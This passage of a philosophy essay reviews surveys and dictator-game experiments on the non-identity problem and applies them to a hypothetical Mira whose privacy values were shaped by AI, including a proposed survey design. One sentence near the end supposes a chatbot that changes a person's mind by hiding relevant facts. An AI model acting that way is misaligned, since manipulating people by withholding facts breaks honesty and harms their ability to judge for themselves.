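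## What people judge when those affected would not otherwise exist

Suppose that at 25 Mira complains in public that AI has left her careless with her health records, and a spokesman for the AI industry replies that she would not exist without AI. Philosophers disagree about whether his reply is sound. Surveys and experiments can help to show whether the public would accept it. Few researchers have studied this, and their studies concern health, money and natural resources, not AI or people's values.

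### Zika, a teenage mother and depleted resources

In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) based a survey on the Zika virus, which can cause brain abnormalities in a baby whose mother catches it during pregnancy. Participants chose between funding mosquito repellent, which protects babies women would have conceived anyway, and funding contraception, which lets women delay pregnancy until the danger has passed and so have different babies.

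The team recruited readers of the online magazine Aeon in January 2017. Of the 1,313 people who started the survey, 763 finished it. Half of those who finished had a graduate degree, 47% had studied philosophy at university, and 20% had already read about the non-identity problem.

After choosing, participants read an explanation of how the two programmes differ. With repellent, a woman has a healthy girl, Tanya, who would otherwise have been born with an abnormally small head. With contraception, the same woman waits and has a healthy boy, Thomas, and Tanya never exists. Participants then chose again, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer contraception) to 7 (strongly prefer repellent). The average rose from 4.26 to 4.40, a small but statistically significant change, mostly because some supporters of contraception no longer had a preference.

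Anyone who accepted the person-affecting view would have had a strong reason to switch to repellent, since contraception makes no child better off. In optional comments after the explanation, 135 people mentioned the point about identity. Of these, 116 indicated that it had not influenced them, and only 14 indicated that it had decided their choice. Supporters of repellent were more likely to worry that contraception would limit women's freedom to have children. *Zika, contraception and the non-identity problem* (Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier, smaller survey, which found no statistically significant change in preferences after an explanation.

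The 2019 survey also included Parfit's cases of the fourteen-year-old girl and Depletion. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about each, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree):

| Statement | Fourteen-year-old girl | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| The choice was wrong | 4.05 | 2.53 |
| It harmed the child or future people | 3.95 | 2.37 |
| They could blame whoever made it | 3.74 | 2.11 |

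Participants were divided about the girl, but most condemned Depletion, although in both cases the people supposedly harmed would not otherwise have existed. Doolabh and colleagues suggest that concern for the environment may explain the difference, because many people already have firm opinions about the environment and few have thought much about teenagers who intend to become pregnant.

Someone who calls Depletion harmful may reject the comparative account of harm, but she may also have missed the point about identity or been thinking of people already alive, who would breathe dirtier air. The team explained the point but did not directly check that participants understood it. Some may not have, since many justified their choice between the Zika programmes by saying that one would be more effective, although the survey described them as equally effective. But people who had read about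 the problem before were slightly less likely to say that Depletion harms anyone (a correlation of 0.12), which suggests that some participants did follow the argument.

### Sharing a dollar

People may say that an act is wrong and still do it when their own money is at stake. In *No Harm Done?*, Kopec and Bruner therefore used the dictator game, an economics experiment in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the ordinary version, 177 "dictators" each had one dollar to share with one recipient.

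In the second version, each of 176 dictators faced eleven possible recipients, and the experimenters had assigned each recipient a different amount, from nothing to a dollar in steps of ten cents. If the dictator gave 20 cents, the money went to the person assigned 20 cents, and the other ten never learned there had been a game. The person who got 20 cents could not complain that a more generous dictator would have given her more, because the money would then have gone to somebody else. Mira is in a similar position if she complains that AI became widespread.

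| | One recipient | Eleven possible recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 23.8 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Dictators who kept everything | 56 of 177 | 81 of 176 |
| Dictators who gave half | 38 of 177 | 21 of 176 |
| Players who thought that giving nothing harms the recipient | 45% | 19% |

Dictators in the second version had to correctly answer three questions about how the game worked before choosing, so they probably understood that their choice determined who got the money. Kopec and Bruner concluded that many people feel less moral pressure to be generous when a choice changes who is affected.

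However, their game did not change who existed. All eleven recipients were real people, and a dictator who gave 50 cents to one of them left the other ten without a bonus. That could reduce generosity for reasons unrelated to the non-identity problem. People tend to give less as the number in need grows, and some may see little point in treating one recipient fairly when ten get nothing.

Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, added a third version to separate these explanations. It also has eleven possible recipients, but a random draw picks one after the dictator has decided how much to give, so the decision doesn't affect who gets the money. The study analysed the decisions of 814 Americans, who played all three versions in random order.

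In each person's first decision, the closest match to the earlier experiment, they found no sign that people gave less when their choice determined the recipient. Gifts were 2.7 cents higher than in the ordinary game. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 cents lower to 7.0 cents higher, which excludes the 8.3-cent fall that Kopec and Bruner had found. This makes the first result much less secure, but doesn't prove it was a fluke, because the samples came from different websites and the instructions differed.

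Across all three decisions, people gave 1.1 cents less than in the ordinary game when a random draw picked the recipient and 1.4 cents less when their own choice did. These two drops did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota attribute the fall to the larger number of recipients. The change in equal splits fits their explanation less well, because equal splits became less common by 4.4 percentage points with the random draw and by a significantly larger 6.9 points when the choice determined the recipient. About 12% of people gave less when their choice determined the recipient than when the draw did, though two-thirds gave the same amount in every version.

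They also asked participants about depleting natural resources, then asked a similar question after summarising the non-identity problem. Most participants thought both times that we can harm future people, and agreement was higher after the summary. However, the article describes the first question inconsistently. According to the methods section, participants rated the claim that depletion does *not* harm future generations, but according to the results section, they rated the claim that it does. The responses are good evidence that the argument persuades few people only if the second description is correct. The article reports attention checks but no quiz like the one in the earlier experiment, so some participants may have agreed without following the argument.

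### How much this says about AI

If people reacted to the spokesman as they did to Depletion, most would reject his reply. But Mira's complaint may seem more like the complaint of the fourteen-year-old's child, which divided people. She has a good life and an expensive insurance policy, whereas people under Depletion have much worse lives than the people who would have existed instead.

Health and money are also easier to judge than values. Nearly everyone thinks a brain abnormality is bad for a child, but people disagree about whether indifference to privacy is bad. Someone who denies that AI distorted Mira's values may have accepted the spokesman's argument, or may not care much about privacy.

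People may reject the spokesman's reply for different reasons. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota treat the belief that depletion harms future people as evidence for the No-Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether the same people would have existed anyway. But a person can hold that belief because she uses a different account of harm. If the public thinks AI harmed Mira, it thinks Mira has a grievance. It can also reject the reply without thinking she has one, if it thinks only that Arden has gone worse than it otherwise would have.

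These results cannot show whether the reply is sound, since a large majority can be wrong about a moral argument. But they do count against defending it on the grounds that the comparative account of harm is common sense. In the ordinary dictator game, 55% of players did not think that giving nothing harmed the recipient, although she would have been better off with a gift. In the version with eleven recipients, 19% thought it did harm her, although she could not have received more. No single account of harm fits all these answers, and Kopec and Bruner suggest that people may apply the word differently in different situations.

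### A survey about Mira

A survey could test the spokesman's reply by giving each person one of two stories at random. In both, Mira has an AI tutor from the age of four, grows up caring little about privacy, and is glad to be alive. In the first story, her mother is already pregnant with her when AI becomes widespread. In the second, her parents meet through AI some years later, and she would never have been born without it.

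Everyone would then answer the same questions:

1. If AI had not become widespread, would Mira have existed?
2. Did AI make Mira worse off than she would have been?
3. Did AI distort Mira's values?
4. Did AI distort the values of people in Arden?
5. Is it bad for someone to care little about privacy?

The first question checks whether people understood the story. The fifth identifies those who see nothing wrong with Mira's values, whatever the cause. If people accept the non-identity reply, fewer of them should answer yes to the second question after reading the second story. Their answers to the third question might not change if they are judging how Mira acquired her values.

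To test this explanation, researchers could also vary whether the tutor lies to Mira about what happens to health records. If lying makes people much more likely to call her values distorted, while the story of her parents makes little difference, the explanation is probably right.

A small survey that found no difference between the stories would not show that people think identity is irrelevant. If 400 people read each story and answered on a scale, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way, which is narrow enough to rule out a moderate effect but not a very small one.

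### Talking as if nobody had noticed the problem

If the public doesn't find the non-identity problem persuasive, people who discuss AI might do better to leave it out. Parfit ended his 1983 paper on energy policy by asking whether we should ignore the point about identity when we discuss social policies. We could then keep saying that Depletion is against the interests of people in the distant future, although this is false.

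Hoffmann (2020), in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, takes Parfit to suggest that we should act as if we had never realised that the problem exists. But Parfit's answer depended on whether people believe identity makes a moral difference. He thought the false claim was permissible for those who believe, as he did, that it makes none. For them the claim is "a convenient form of short-hand" and not seriously misleading. For people who think identity does matter, he said it would be dishonest to conceal the point. He admitted that in their position he would be tempted to do so anyway, because he did not want anyone to conclude that we can care less about the distant future.

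Applied to AI, the shorthand would let a critic say that AI has made the people of 2100 care less about privacy than they would have otherwise. In the invented figures for Arden, differences in who was born explained less than one percentage point of the 12.4-point gap between the two towns, so the shorthand would be nearly accurate about how much AI had influenced people. It would also keep a public debate about tutors and feeds from shifting to the details of conception. Kopec and Bruner worry that publicising the problem in talks, podcasts and magazines might make people more selfish, and that they may have been wrong to write their article. Their worry has less force now that a larger experiment has failed to reproduce their main result.

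The main objection is that a speaker who uses the shorthand is asking people to rely on a claim he believes is false. Someone who thinks it matters whether AI left anyone worse off would be misled about the fact her judgement depends on. A critic of AI has a further reason to avoid the shorthand. If he objects to a chatbot that changes Tomas's mind by hiding relevant facts, he can't comfortably win Tomas's support by hiding an argument from him.

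The shorthand also doesn't show whether AI changed people's minds or only who was born. If AI changed people's minds, Arden might respond by changing its tutors, but that would do nothing about a membership effect.

Courts may not be able to ignore the problem either. In *The non-identity problem in climate ethics*, Nedevska (2019) thinks there is often good reason to set it aside in practical politics but expects exceptions. One example is a lawsuit in which Oakland and San Francisco wanted five energy companies to pay for sea walls. A judge dismissed the case in 2018, partly because the cities had not shown that the sea would have stopped rising without the companies' activities in California. The non-identity problem played no part in this decision, but Nedevska argues that it could defeat a claim on behalf of distant future people in a similar way. If Mira sued AI companies over the spread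 of AI, their lawyers would have good reason to point out that she would not exist without it.

In a 2016 talk, Parfit discussed the non-identity problem again, saying he wanted to undo some of the damage he had done by writing about it. According to Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, he regretted that many philosophers had come to see the problem as an obstacle to justifying our duties to the environment, when he had expected most people to accept the No-Difference View.

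A critic of AI can likewise say that people in Arden in 2100 will care less about privacy than the people who would have lived there without AI. That claim may be hard to prove, but it doesn't depend on the two groups being the same people.
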